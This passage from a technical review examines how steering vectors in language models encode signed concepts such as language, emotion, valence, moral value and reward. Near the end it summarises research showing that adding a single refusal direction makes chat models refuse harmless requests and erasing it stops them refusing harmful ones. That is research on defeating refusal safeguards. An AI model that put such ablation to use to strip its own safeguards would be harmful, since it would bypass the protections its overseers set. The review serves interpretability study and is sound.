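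In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reversing a steering push also reverses one of its side effects. They compared 23 ways of controlling a model, most of them steering methods, and noticed that some weak pushes towards a concept slightly improved performance on other tasks. They then ran the multiple-choice test MMLU on Gemma-2-2B-it, steering at layer 20 with positive and negative strengths. When they reversed the push, some of the gains disappeared and others turned into losses.

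A mirror image would also turn a gain into a loss, so that result does not show the asymmetry they describe. A gain that vanishes does not fit a mirror image, because if the forward push adds one point and the backward push adds nothing, the odd and even parts are both half a point. However, the vanishing gains could still be a scale artefact. The chart of results gives no numerical values, and MMLU accuracy may miss small shifts in log-odds because it changes only when a push alters the model's top answer.

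The test still helps explain what caused the gains. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, had found a similar small improvement on a harder version of MMLU and suggested that weak steering might act as beneficial noise. Noise has no preferred direction, so the reversed vector should help about as much as the original, but it did not for the gains that Yang and colleagues tested this way.

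### Is it easier to steer towards English?

The largest reported asymmetry concerns language. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) took pairs of translated sentences and found the principal component that best separated the two languages at each layer. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so Srivastav oriented each one towards the target language, then added the vector at many layers and strengths while the model generated text. An output counted as a success if it scored at least 0.8 for the target language and its repetition rate was below 0.5.

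| Model and other language | Success steering away from English | Success steering towards English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, Chinese | 0.288 | 0.518 |
| Llama 1B, Chinese | 0.147 | 0.462 |
| Qwen 9B, Chinese | 0.066 | 0.825 |
| Llama 8B, Chinese | 0.137 | 0.365 |
| Gemma 12B, Chinese | 0.209 | 0.345 |
| Granite 8B, Chinese | 0.111 | 0.464 |
| Qwen 2B, Spanish | 0.232 | 0.447 |
| Llama 1B, Spanish | 0.202 | 0.359 |

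English had the advantage in all eight rows. Random vectors of the same length barely changed the language in the Qwen 2B model, so the effect depends on the vector. Neither direction had a consistent advantage between Chinese and Spanish.

However, the table compares a push and its reverse on different text. One column starts from prompts that normally produce English and the other from prompts that normally produce Chinese or Spanish, and these starting points aren't equally far from the threshold. Without steering, the Qwen 2B model's replies to Chinese prompts were 89% Chinese characters, which gives them an English score of 0.11. Its replies to English prompts contained almost no Chinese. If we treat the scores as probabilities, moving from 0.11 to 0.8 takes a shift of about 3.5 in log-odds, while moving from 0.01 to 0.8 takes about 6. A model with a perfectly linear response would therefore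 reach the threshold sooner in the English direction, so the scale artefact could account for a large part of the difference.

Another of Srivastav's experiments suggests a related explanation, that the point where the model switches languages is off-centre. Instead of pushing, Srivastav set the language coordinate of the Qwen 2B model to its average over both languages. At the last layer, this cut the share of Chinese characters in replies to Chinese prompts from 89% to 17.6%. If a state midway between the languages mostly produces English, the switching point lies on the Chinese side of the middle, and it takes a smaller shift to switch from Chinese to English than back. The same change at early and middle layers had little effect, so this explanation is incomplete. An off-centre switching point would be a real property of the model, and probably reflects how much English it was trained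 on. But it concerns where zero lies on the axis, and is compatible with equal pushes having equal and opposite effects.

### Adding praise and subtracting criticism

Soo and colleagues report an asymmetry between the two ends of a vector. They ran texts with and without a desired quality through a sparse autoencoder and subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's. For praise, the latents with large positive differences included "expressions of positive feedback and encouragement" (2.06) and "expressions of good wishes" (1.15). Those with large negative differences included scepticism and criticism (−2.09), misbehaviour (−1.57), crime, sarcasm and fatigue. Soo and colleagues conclude that instances of a concept cluster together, while its alternatives are scattered.

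They also varied how many latents from each end they used in a steering vector. Including negative latents often made steering worse, so they used only positive ones, between one and eight at a time.

Neither result comes from testing one vector in both directions, since nobody subtracted the praise vector to see whether the model became critical. The scale artefact can't be ruled out either, because the outcome measure was a language model's rating of the behaviour multiplied by its rating of coherence, with ten samples for each combination. The positive list is also more mixed than it appears in the summary. Its largest entry (3.13) is a latent for sentence starters and transitional phrases, and another responds to mathematical notation.

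The scatter at the negative end may come from the researchers' examples. For a vector about conspiracy theories, the texts without conspiracy theories included remarks about rain, a phone battery and a new film, and one of the resulting negative latents responds to descriptions of the weather. Soo and colleagues note that the negative latents depend heavily on the choice of these texts. Subtracting latents might also work badly for a simpler reason. If a text contains no criticism, there is none to remove, and subtracting a criticism latent's dictionary vector pushes the hidden state to a side that the latent was never trained to describe.

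### When a push towards a behaviour reduces it

Strong enough steering often fails in both directions. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, steered two Llama 3 models with strengths from −10 to +10 and counted how often they gave the answer that matched the target behaviour. The share of matching answers rose only at strengths between 0 and +2 in the model with 8 billion parameters, and between 0 and +6 in the model with 70 billion. The share fell at every other strength.

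Beyond those limits, steering forwards and steering backwards move the count in the same direction, as in the bottom row of the invented example. Stretching the percentage scale can't remove this effect. But Hao and colleagues attribute the fall to gibberish, which matches neither answer, so the count no longer measures the behaviour. Such damage is mostly even (similar in both directions), because steering either way can push a hidden state out of its normal range. Hao and colleagues found something similar on 540 questions unlike those used to compute the vectors. The combined score for behaviour and coherence was not skewed towards positive strengths, although one would expect it to be if the vectors had a working orientation.

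*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds the same rise and fall in how strongly a model expresses a trait as steering strength increases. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compares steering towards and away from six personas in two models, and finds that coherence collapses earlier and more steeply when steering towards them. Perplexity, a second measure of text quality, doesn't fully match this asymmetry, so some of it may depend on how one scores coherence.

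Steering forwards can also have the opposite of its intended effect without producing gibberish. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the matching answer, Im and Li found that the difference-in-means vector lowered that answer's average probability for all seven behaviours, by between 6.6 and 53.3 points. They attribute this to the vector being designed to move non-matching examples to where matching ones lie. They prove that the average difference is the single shift that does this with the smallest mean squared error. In their account, the same shift makes examples that are already there overshoot.

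This result only partly rules out the scale artefact. Answers that start above 50% have more room to fall than to rise, so the average loss in probability may exaggerate the loss in log-odds or even hide a gain. But an average fall of 53 points requires real falls on many questions. The length of the vector probably matters too. Vectors from a trained classifier raised the probability on the same kind of questions by 1.4 to 12.4 points. In the case that Im and Li plot, the classifier's vector has a similar direction to the difference in means but is much shorter. We would expect this pattern if a moderate push helps and a long one goes too far.

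*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest evidence on the scale. The researchers steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 data sets about its behaviour and opinions, computing each vector from 250 examples and testing it on 500 others. One data set asks whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. They measured the difference in score between the two answers with and without steering, which avoids distortion from using probabilities or omitting a baseline. The vectors worked on average, but for about a third of the test questions, steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the other. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the data set, and a vector with no consistent effect would give 50%.

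So a vector often points towards the behaviour on average, but not for many of the texts people apply it to. In the expansion above, the first-order effect is a(g·v), and g depends on the text. Where g·v is negative, the vector points away from the behaviour. Braun and colleagues found fewer reversals in data sets where the differences between individual pairs of matching and non-matching answers point the same way as the average difference.

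Most of these experiments used only a strength of +1, so when a question moves the wrong way, we don't know how it would respond at −1. If the log-odds fall by 1 at +1 and rise by 1 at −1, the vector has an orientation on that question, opposite to the usual one. If they fall by 1 at both strengths, the effect is purely even and the vector has no orientation there. The follow-up thesis uses negative strengths, but only for the average curve over all questions and its slope, which can't separate the two cases. Separating them would require steering on the same question in both directions and recording both results.

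### Different vectors with the same effect

Even if a steering vector v reliably pushes the output one way, many other vectors may do the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove this for small pushes. The *null space* of J, the matrix of next-token responses, is the set of vectors v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. Adding such a vector to v doesn't change the output, since J(v + v₀) = Jv. A researcher who sees only the outputs can't tell v from v + v₀, so the steering vector isn't identifiable.

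Suppose Jv depends on only the first two coordinates of v. The vectors (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) then have the same first-order effect, although their cosine is −0.92. Reversing either vector reverses its effect. In general, v and −v have the same first-order effect only if Jv = 0, in which case neither has any. Observing the outputs can therefore determine the sign of a vector that has a first-order effect without determining its axis. Independent component analysis, by contrast, determines the axis but not the sign.

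Venkatesh and Kurapath's formal test of equivalence would treat v and −v as different, because it requires equal outputs at every strength. Their terminology obscures this by calling v and −v the same direction. They call the axis non-identifiable, but nothing in their proof makes the sign ambiguous.

How large the null space is in practice is less clear. A model with 50,000 tokens and 4,096 coordinates gives J far more rows than columns, so J may have no null space at all. A vector also has to be in the null space for every prompt to be undetectable in general. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate its size from how the hidden states of 200 prompts vary, and find that almost all the variation lies in 57 to 139 dimensions. But 200 hidden states can't vary in more than 199 dimensions, so if each prompt supplies one, over 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would count as inert before anyone looked at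 an output. A direction in which the prompts happen not to differ could still have a strong effect when someone pushes along it. They acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between the two. (Their percentages also look miscalculated. They report inert shares of 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, where their own formula gives about 99% and 93%.)

Their main experiment adds a random vector at right angles to v and checks whether steering still works. They tested five traits, including politeness, sentiment and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and scored the outputs with classifiers. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference between steering with and without the addition was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They treat anything under 0.2 as negligible. In a later test with 50 random vectors, the differences for sentiment and for politeness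 in Llama were between 0.24 and 0.29, and when they varied the type of prompt, some differences reached about 0.7.

A small effect on the trait is expected because, to first order, a trait score responds only to the component of a push along its own gradient, and a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has almost no such component. The random vector is still outside the null space of J, as the next-token scores show. The table compares how far those scores move when steering begins with how far they then move when a random perpendicular vector of the same length is added.

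| | Qwen: adding v | Qwen: then adding the random vector | Llama: adding v | Llama: then adding the random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

A vector in the null space would give zeros in the second and fourth columns. In Qwen, the random vector moved the scores 85% to 105% as far as steering did.

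Venkatesh and Kurapath draw a more favourable conclusion because replacing v with a random vector produces a larger distance than these in every case. But replacing v both removes its effect and adds the random vector's. If the two effects are unrelated, the distance should be the square root of the sum of their squared sizes. For formality in Qwen, this is √(43.7² + 40.9²) ≈ 59.9, close to the reported 57.8. The other nine cases are also fairly close to the prediction, so the comparison provides little evidence about a null space.

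Venkatesh and Kurapath compare two sentiment vectors for Llama, a difference in means and a first principal component. The vectors have a cosine of −0.54, yet the outputs they produced differed by only 0.19 standard deviations in sentiment. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the vectors as pointing in nearly opposite directions, but the angle between them is about 123°. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the software could equally well have returned the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54 and an angle of 57°.

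The equal effects would still be remarkable if both vectors changed sentiment a great deal, but checking this requires a comparison with no steering. The only such comparisons are a chart of trait scores at several strengths, including zero, and the distances between next-token scores. The distances show that steering changed the output, but not that it changed sentiment. Neither comparison covers the principal component. If neither vector affected sentiment much, their effects would look equal for that reason alone. This is a serious possibility, because the same two kinds of vector had very different effects in Im and Li's experiments.

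Steering with the principal component in both signs, and comparing the results with an unsteered model, would help settle this. If the component has a real effect on sentiment, reversing it should reverse most of that effect, so at most one sign could match the difference in means. If both signs match, neither method had much effect on sentiment.

Braun and colleagues provide better evidence that different vectors can have similar effects. They computed vectors from the same examples with seven styles of prompt, and the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Compared with no steering, all seven styles shifted the answers in the intended direction on average, by similar amounts. Because the cosines were all positive, these results don't show that vectors with a negative cosine can have similar effects, but the three-coordinate example shows that this is possible in principle. A negative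 cosine between a vector for "good" and a vector for "bad" would therefore not be enough to show that they have opposite effects on what a model writes.

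## Whether "bad" is represented as the opposite of "good"

Arithmetic alone can produce a negative cosine between a vector for "good" and a vector for "bad". The difference-in-means vectors for good minus bad and bad minus good always have a cosine of −1, as do the two class averages when each is measured from their midpoint. This holds for any two classes of text, even in a model with random weights. Adding a third class of neutral texts can show whether a model represents "bad" as the opposite of "good", which two classes alone can't.

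### The three-class test

Let G, B and N be the average hidden states for good, bad and neutral texts. As with the latents for cruelty and kindness, a cosine near −1 between G − N and B − N is evidence that good and bad are opposite ends of a single axis, and a cosine near 0 is evidence that they are two separate features.

| | G | B | N | G − N | B − N | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One two-sided axis | (3, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | −1 |
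| Two separate features | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Good and bad on the same side | (3, 1) | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 |

Bad minus good is (−4, 0) in the top row and (−2, 2) in the middle row. Either vector would work as a probe or a steering vector, so a researcher with only good and bad texts wouldn't notice the difference between the two models. A text with both a good and a bad side, such as a report of a rescue in which the rescuer dies, could reveal it. If the good and bad contributions add, the text is at (1, 1) in the top row, where it looks neutral, and at (3, 3) in the middle row, where it looks both good and bad. The bottom row could arise if the neutral texts were flat in tone and all the others were emotional.

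Swapping the names "good" and "bad" doesn't change the cosine, and neither does a half-turn of the model's coordinates. A shear can change a cosine of 0, as it did for harm and rudeness, but not a cosine of exactly −1 or 1. Every linear change of coordinates preserves whether the three averages lie on one line and, if they do, whether the neutral one is in the middle.

The result also depends on which texts count as neutral. In the next table, the good texts are always at (2, 0) and the bad ones at (−2, 0).

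| Neutral texts | N | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same topics and style as the others | (0, 0) | −1 |
| Weather reports, which differ in topic | (0, −2) | 0 |
| Computer code, which differs even more | (0, −4) | 0.6 |
| Small talk so cheerful that it lies beyond the good texts | (3, 0) | 1 |

A poor choice of neutral texts can also make separate features look like opposites. Suppose good texts are at (2, 0), bad texts at (0, 2) and texts with neither quality at (0, 0). The correct cosine between the good and bad directions, measured from (0, 0), is 0. If the neutral texts are instead lukewarm reviews at (1, 1), with a little praise and a little criticism, the cosine is −1. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids a similar confusion about truth by adding a third class, "neither", to true and false, for statements that the model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts.

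Random error in the neutral average also tends to raise the cosine, because both differences subtract that average and the error shifts them in the same direction. Using a separate half of the neutral texts for each difference removes this bias. Matching the neutral texts to the others by topic and repeating the test with several neutral sets would also help. Alternatively, the baseline could come from the model's own behaviour. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones in its measures of how well things are going for a model.

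### Reward, punishment and a neutral move

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) come closest to running this test. They used reinforcement learning to train several language models to move through a maze of emoji, where a triangular ruler brought a reward, a card index brought a penalty and a receipt was neutral. They then computed one vector for moves that led to a reward and another for moves that led to a penalty.

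Adding the punishment vector made the models describe themselves more negatively, backtrack, refuse requests and express uncertainty. The reward vector had the opposite effects, and the two vectors were "nearly antiparallel". Han and colleagues interpret the vectors' shared axis as representing *functional welfare*, an estimate of how well things are going for the model's goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

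Each vector compares one type of move with the other two pooled. In comments on *How's it going?*, Han explains that they included neutral moves mainly to test whether the vectors were antiparallel, since with only two classes they would have been antiparallel automatically. But pooling still builds in a good deal of opposition. If G − N and B − N have equal lengths and a cosine of c, the pooled vectors have a cosine of (1.25c − 1)/(1.25 − c).

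| Cosine measured from neutral | Cosine of the pooled vectors |
|---|---|
| −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.93 |
| 0 | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 |

Two separate features would therefore have a cosine of −0.80, which could be mistaken for near-opposition. But Han also reports a version that uses only the neutral moves as the baseline, and the vectors are still antiparallel. The neutral average lies between the other two, although Han calls the arrangement "more of a triangle than a straight line". This is the most direct evidence that a model can represent good and bad on opposite sides of neutral. However, a neutral move may not be neutral for the model's goals, since it could count as slight progress towards the reward or as a missed chance.

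Han and colleagues also swapped which emoji was rewarded and which was punished, and the effects followed the reward, so the poles don't come from anything the models associated with rulers or card indexes. The vectors also worked in models without any maze training, which suggests that the training used an existing axis. The mirrored steering effects add less evidence than they seem to, because if two vectors are nearly antiparallel, adding one is almost the same as subtracting the other.

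### Axes built from emotions

Comparing several emotions can also build in opposition. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for eight emotions in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. From each emotion's average, they subtracted the mean of the other seven averages. The eight vectors therefore sum to zero, so if they all have the same length, the average cosine between two of them is −1/7 in any model.

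Khan and colleagues' valence direction runs from the average of sadness, anger, fear and disgust to the average of joy, love, excitement and gratitude. Swapping the groups would reverse it. Probes that used only the eight emotion scores classified tweets as positive or negative with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger one, so the vectors carry information about sentiment. Khan and colleagues also use 12,810 neutral texts to find directions along which neutral texts vary, and remove those directions from the emotion vectors, but this doesn't show where neutral texts lie relative to good and bad ones. They measure the odd part of the steering effect, which can't show whether one pole is stronger.

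Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, included neutral among nine categories. They wrote a short story for each category, generated 50 paraphrases of it, and averaged a model's hidden states over the paraphrases. They took the first principal component of the nine averages as the valence axis and chose its sign so that joy is positive. They did this in 14 language models with 560 million to 32 billion parameters. The correlation between models' axes was 0.995 within the Qwen3 family but 0.585 across families. Three older, small models fell below the paper's detection threshold.

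Setting the sign by joy determines only one of the nine positions. Inspiration could still fall on the opposite side from joy, or anger on the same side, so agreement about those emotions is evidence of a shared axis. But the calculation treats the neutral average like that of any emotion, so the principal component would exist whether or not neutral lay between the good and bad emotions. Comparing each emotion's average with the neutral one would be a simple addition to this design.

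In a later paper, *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) applied the recipe to language models, image and sound networks, and EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain. Radwan used labelled positive examples to set each axis's sign. For EEG, the principal component put joy and fear on the same side, so making joy positive would have made fear positive too. The component seemed to track how intense an emotion was rather than how pleasant. Radwan replaced it with an axis trained on labels for pleasant and unpleasant videos.

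A simple classifier trained on text separated positive from negative items in all the other media, with an AUROC of 0.961 for images, 0.764 for sounds and 0.828 for EEG. This does not establish a common orientation, because the figures measure how well each axis works in its own medium. The classifier's only input is an item's score on the axis of that item's own medium. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and a classifier with a single weight can only preserve or reverse that order. Classifiers trained on different media therefore all get the same figure on a given target, such as 0.961 for images whether the training data were text, sounds or EEG. The classifier contributes only a sign, and Radwan had already used labels to set the signs of the axes.

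To test whether the models use the axis, Radwan also removed it from their hidden states. This lowered the accuracy of a sentiment classifier reading those states by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, while removing random directions lowered it by less than one point. Radwan points out that removing an axis can't distinguish its poles. Steering along the axis, which can distinguish them, shifted the sentiment of text written by Llama and Mistral models but had no detectable effect in Qwen and Gemma models.

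### Judgement and being on the right track

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, make the strongest claim for a single axis. They asked eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families whether they supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." Their axis is the first principal component of the hidden states just before the answer, with "support" as the positive pole. They call it the Valence-Assent Axis because they think it represents both what is good and what the model accepts as true.

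Steering towards "support" also made all eight models rate news headlines as more positive. In Qwen2.5-14B, it shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". These results would still hold if the poles were swapped, because "support" and "positive" would remain on the same side of the axis. They are good evidence that the two kinds of judgement share something that affects the output.

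The evidence that they share an axis is weaker. Lu and colleagues built a separate valence axis from words that the models classified as positive or negative. In Qwen2.5-14B, the words' scores on the two axes correlated at 0.964, but the axis vectors correlated at only 0.556. Across the eight models, the score correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 and the vector correlations from 0.33 to 0.68. If we treat the vector correlations as cosines, the angles between the axes range from about 47° to 71°.

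Scores along two directions can be perfectly correlated even when the directions differ. If all positive words lie at (1, 0) and all negative words at (−1, 0), their scores are 1 and −1 along (1, 0), and 0.6 and −0.6 along (0.6, 0.8). The correlation is 1, but the directions are 53° apart. When texts form two groups, any direction that isn't at right angles to the difference between the groups gives almost the same scores, apart from scale. The high correlations therefore show that the judgement axis separates positive from negative words, but they don't show that it coincides with the valence axis. The same caution applies to truth. For simple claims about alphabetical order in Qwen2.5-14B, the scores had a correlation of 0.995, while the vectors had a correlation of 0.640.

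Lu and colleagues chose statements so that support and opposition were roughly balanced, and included no neutral class. However, the second principal component in Qwen2.5-14B seems to track how strong a judgement is. If strongly supported and strongly opposed statements have similar values on this component and mild ones have a different value, the mild ones don't lie on the line between them. The three groups would then form a triangle, as Han describes for the maze.

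Another of their results differs between the poles, though the axis may not be the cause. When they pushed Qwen2.5-14B as far as their method allowed while it wrote about debatable claims, 66.7% of its arguments were sound at the "oppose" end and 36.7% at the "support" end. Many of those claims were conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, which are easier to argue against than for. They also set the largest push separately for each direction, so the two pushes may have differed in size. Rewording each claim to state its opposite would help show whether the difference comes from the axis.

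Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, study a narrower kind of good, which is whether a model is on track to achieve its goal. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 as feedback. In the next paragraph after the player discovered the rule, the researchers took Qwen3-8B's average hidden state after the point where the text satisfies the rule and subtracted its average before that point. This order of subtraction makes success the positive pole.

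They then steered the model in both directions on competition mathematics and programming problems.

| | Towards high value | Towards low value |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "yes" when asked if its solution will be correct | more often | less often |
| Backtracks while solving a problem | less often | more often |
| Code | shorter, fewer comments | longer, rambling comments |

When they asked whether the solution would be *incorrect*, steering towards high value made "yes" less likely. The axis therefore doesn't just represent saying yes. Reversing the subtraction would relabel the columns, but confidence would still go with less backtracking. (The tokens after the rule is satisfied also come later in the paragraph, so the axis might partly track position. Position alone wouldn't explain why the effect reverses with the question.)

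The axis comes from two classes, but one experiment adds control words as a reference point. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey trained some copies of the model to prefer a particular word and others to avoid one. Using the preferred word in a program's variable names led to fewer comments and shorter code, while using the avoided word led to more comments and longer code. Control words changed little. Training can therefore move a word to either side of an ordinary one, as we would expect of a two-sided axis. The experiment measures only behaviour and positions along one line, so it can't rule out a further difference at right angles to that line.

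### Do good and bad news take different routes?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, argues that positive and negative valence are not two ends of a single axis. The study covers three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each set of prompts contains good news ("I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today."), bad news with "rejected" in place of "accepted", and a neutral version about receiving an email from the programme.

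Venkatesh ran each model on the neutral prompt, replaced its hidden states at one layer with those from the good-news or bad-news version, and measured the change in a score. The score is the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" minus that of a second group of words. The layer with the largest effect was typically 53% to 66% of the way through the network for good news and 14% to 27% for bad news.

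This result may depend on a sign convention. Venkatesh defines the peak as the layer with the "maximum patch effect" and doesn't mention taking absolute values, although the paper does call the effect's size a magnitude. Bad news should lower the score. Suppose it changes the score by −0.1 at an early layer, −2 at a middle layer and −4 at a late one. The maximum is then −0.1, at the early layer, where the effect is weakest. If the score subtracted the positive words from the negative ones instead, the effects would be 0.1, 2 and 4, and the maximum would be at the late layer. Repeating the analysis with absolute values would show whether this happened.

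The second group of words ("okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry") is also a problem because most of them are neutral. A low score could therefore mean an unenthusiastic reply instead of a sad one. Venkatesh checked that other word lists, including one with "failed" and "rejected", gave average scores of the same sign, but this doesn't test where the effects peak.

Even if bad news does have its effect earlier, the two kinds of news could still lie on the same axis. Venkatesh suggests that words such as "rejected" may simply be easier to recognise without context. The steering results fit a two-sided axis fairly well. Adding the good-news vector to unrelated neutral prompts raised the score for 92% to 100% of them, and subtracting it lowered the score for 70% to 84%. A direct test would compare the good-news and bad-news vectors at the same layer, with both measured from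 the neutral prompts. Venkatesh took them from different layers, so a cosine between them would be hard to interpret. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey found that in Qwen3-8B even a single concept's direction turns by almost 90° around layer 13.

### Good deeds, good grammar and expensive watches

People use "good" for kidney donation and for correct spelling without confusing the two. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models also keep such kinds of value separate. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and varied either the number of grammatical errors or the price of an object in the background. For example, in one sentence about a kidney donation, a nurse wears a cheap watch, and in another version the watch is expensive. In human ratings, morality was almost unrelated to either grammaticality or the objects' prices.

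Many models mixed them up. The table gives correlations for Qwen2.5-7B's ratings.

| Model's rating of | With human moral ratings | With the correct measure |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.97 | 0.97 (human moral ratings) |
| Grammaticality | 0.45 | 0.72 (human grammar ratings) |
| Economic value | 0.73 | 0.30 (retail price) |

Moral content affected the ratings of grammar and price, but grammar and price hardly affected the moral ratings. This asymmetry is between kinds of value, not between good and bad, so swapping "good" and "bad" for all three kinds would leave it unchanged. The effect of moral content also varied between models. GPT-5.4 nano's grammar ratings were almost unaffected by it, but its economic ratings still correlated at 0.46 with the human moral ratings.

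Cho and colleagues computed three difference-in-means vectors in the open models: virtuous minus harmful actions, grammatical minus ungrammatical sentences, and expensive minus cheap objects. None of these comparisons has a neutral class. In Qwen2.5-7B, the sentences' moral and economic scores had a correlation of 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17. The correlation also went from positive to negative in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B. The order of subtraction was the same at every layer, so a sign convention can't explain the change. Reversing the economic vectors would only make the correlation go from negative to positive instead. We would not expect the sign to change if everything good lay at one end of a single axis.

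Cho and colleagues also intervened on the moral vector, using what they call double ablation. This reverses the sign of a hidden state's component along the vector, so that (3, 1) becomes (−3, 1) if the vector is (1, 0). The operation is the same for v and −v. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. If the model's moral judgements depended only on this component, we would expect the correlation to turn negative, so the model probably has moral information in other directions too. (The reversal is around zero and not around the neutral texts. Averages of 3 and 1 become −3 and −1, which swaps their order but also moves both the same way.)

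The same intervention raised the correlation between the model's economic ratings and retail prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and brought the model's grammar ratings closer to human ones. The three kinds of value therefore overlap enough to interfere with one another, but the model also has information about price and grammar that doesn't depend on the moral vector.

### One evaluative axis or several

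The table compares the studies by how they set the sign, whether they used neutral texts, and which of their findings would still hold if the poles were swapped.

| Axis | Positive pole set by | Neutral class | What survives a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and punishment | Which moves earned a reward | Yes, as a baseline in one version | Reward and punishment lie on opposite sides of neutral |
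| Eight emotions | Which four emotions count as positive | Only to remove unwanted variation | The emotion scores predict sentiment |
| Nine emotions | Joy, or labelled positive items | One of the nine groups | Which emotions share a side |
| Support and opposition | The answer "support" | No | "Support" and "positive" share a side |
| On the right track | Order of subtraction | Control words in one experiment | Confidence goes with less backtracking |
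| Good and bad news | Order of subtraction | Yes, as a baseline | Opposite effects on the score, but perhaps not the difference in depth |
| Moral, grammatical and economic value | Order of subtraction | No | Morality affects the other two more than they affect it |

The idea of a "single evaluative axis" includes the claim that, for a given kind of value, bad lies opposite good. The maze experiments support this directly, and the steering results for good news and the word-preference experiment are consistent with it. The evidence is moderate because only the maze study compares the vectors from a neutral baseline, and even there the three groups form a triangle rather than a line.

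The evidence favours partial overlap over the other claim, that all kinds of value share one axis. Suppose a model represents moral goodness as (1, 1, 0) and economic value as (1, 0, 1), where the first coordinate is shared and the other two are each specific to one kind of value. The cosine between these vectors is 0.5, an angle of 60°, within the range Lu and colleagues found for judgement and valence. Pushing along one vector would raise scores on the other, as in their steering experiments. Removing the moral vector could reduce interference without destroying the model's information about prices, as Cho and colleagues found. Partial overlap explains much of what both sides report, but not the change of sign between layers.

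A defender of the single axis could say that the common coordinate is the real evaluation and the other coordinates only encode what the model is evaluating. To test this, researchers could remove the common coordinate and check whether the model can still tell good from bad within each kind. If it can, the remaining coordinates encode evaluations too. The moral ratings that persisted after double ablation suggest that they do, but Cho and colleagues intervened on the whole moral vector rather than on a component shared by all three kinds.

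Kinds of value may also differ in whether they have a neutral point and a negative side. Actions can be good, bad or morally neutral, so the three-class test applies to them. Prices start near zero, so a cheap watch has little value rather than negative value. A sentence without errors is already fully grammatical, so grammar has no neutral level between correct and incorrect. We therefore shouldn't expect a model to represent bad grammar as the opposite of good grammar in the way that it might represent cruelty as the opposite of kindness.

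## What "more harmful" means for harmfulness, refusal and persona directions

"Harmful" is as ambiguous as "good". Researchers looking for harmfulness inside a chat model may mean its classification of a request as harmful, its tendency to refuse, or something that makes its own behaviour harmful. The table gives four invented cases in which these three do not all occur together.

| Topic of the request | Reply | Model judges the request harmful | Model refuses | Model's conduct is harmful |
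|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging a doctor's note | Declines | yes | yes | no |
| Forging a doctor's note | Writes the note | yes | no | yes |
| Closing a frozen computer program | Declines | no | yes | no |
| Treating a small burn | Gives dangerous advice | no | no | yes |

Strengthening a model's judgement that a request is harmful tends to make the model refuse, so its output becomes safer, whereas strengthening a harmful persona makes its output worse. A push "towards harm" can therefore make a model safer or more dangerous, even if every vector has the sign its name suggests.

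### Judging a request and refusing it

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Adding it made a model refuse even harmless requests, and erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. They computed the direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean activation on harmful ones.

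The labels in this recipe describe the requests, not the replies. The order of subtraction made "harmful request" the positive pole, and only the steering experiment showed that this is also the "refuse" pole. If a model refuses nearly all harmful requests and few others, harmfulness and refusal have almost the same labels, as truth and the correct answer did for allies in Jayabahu's game.

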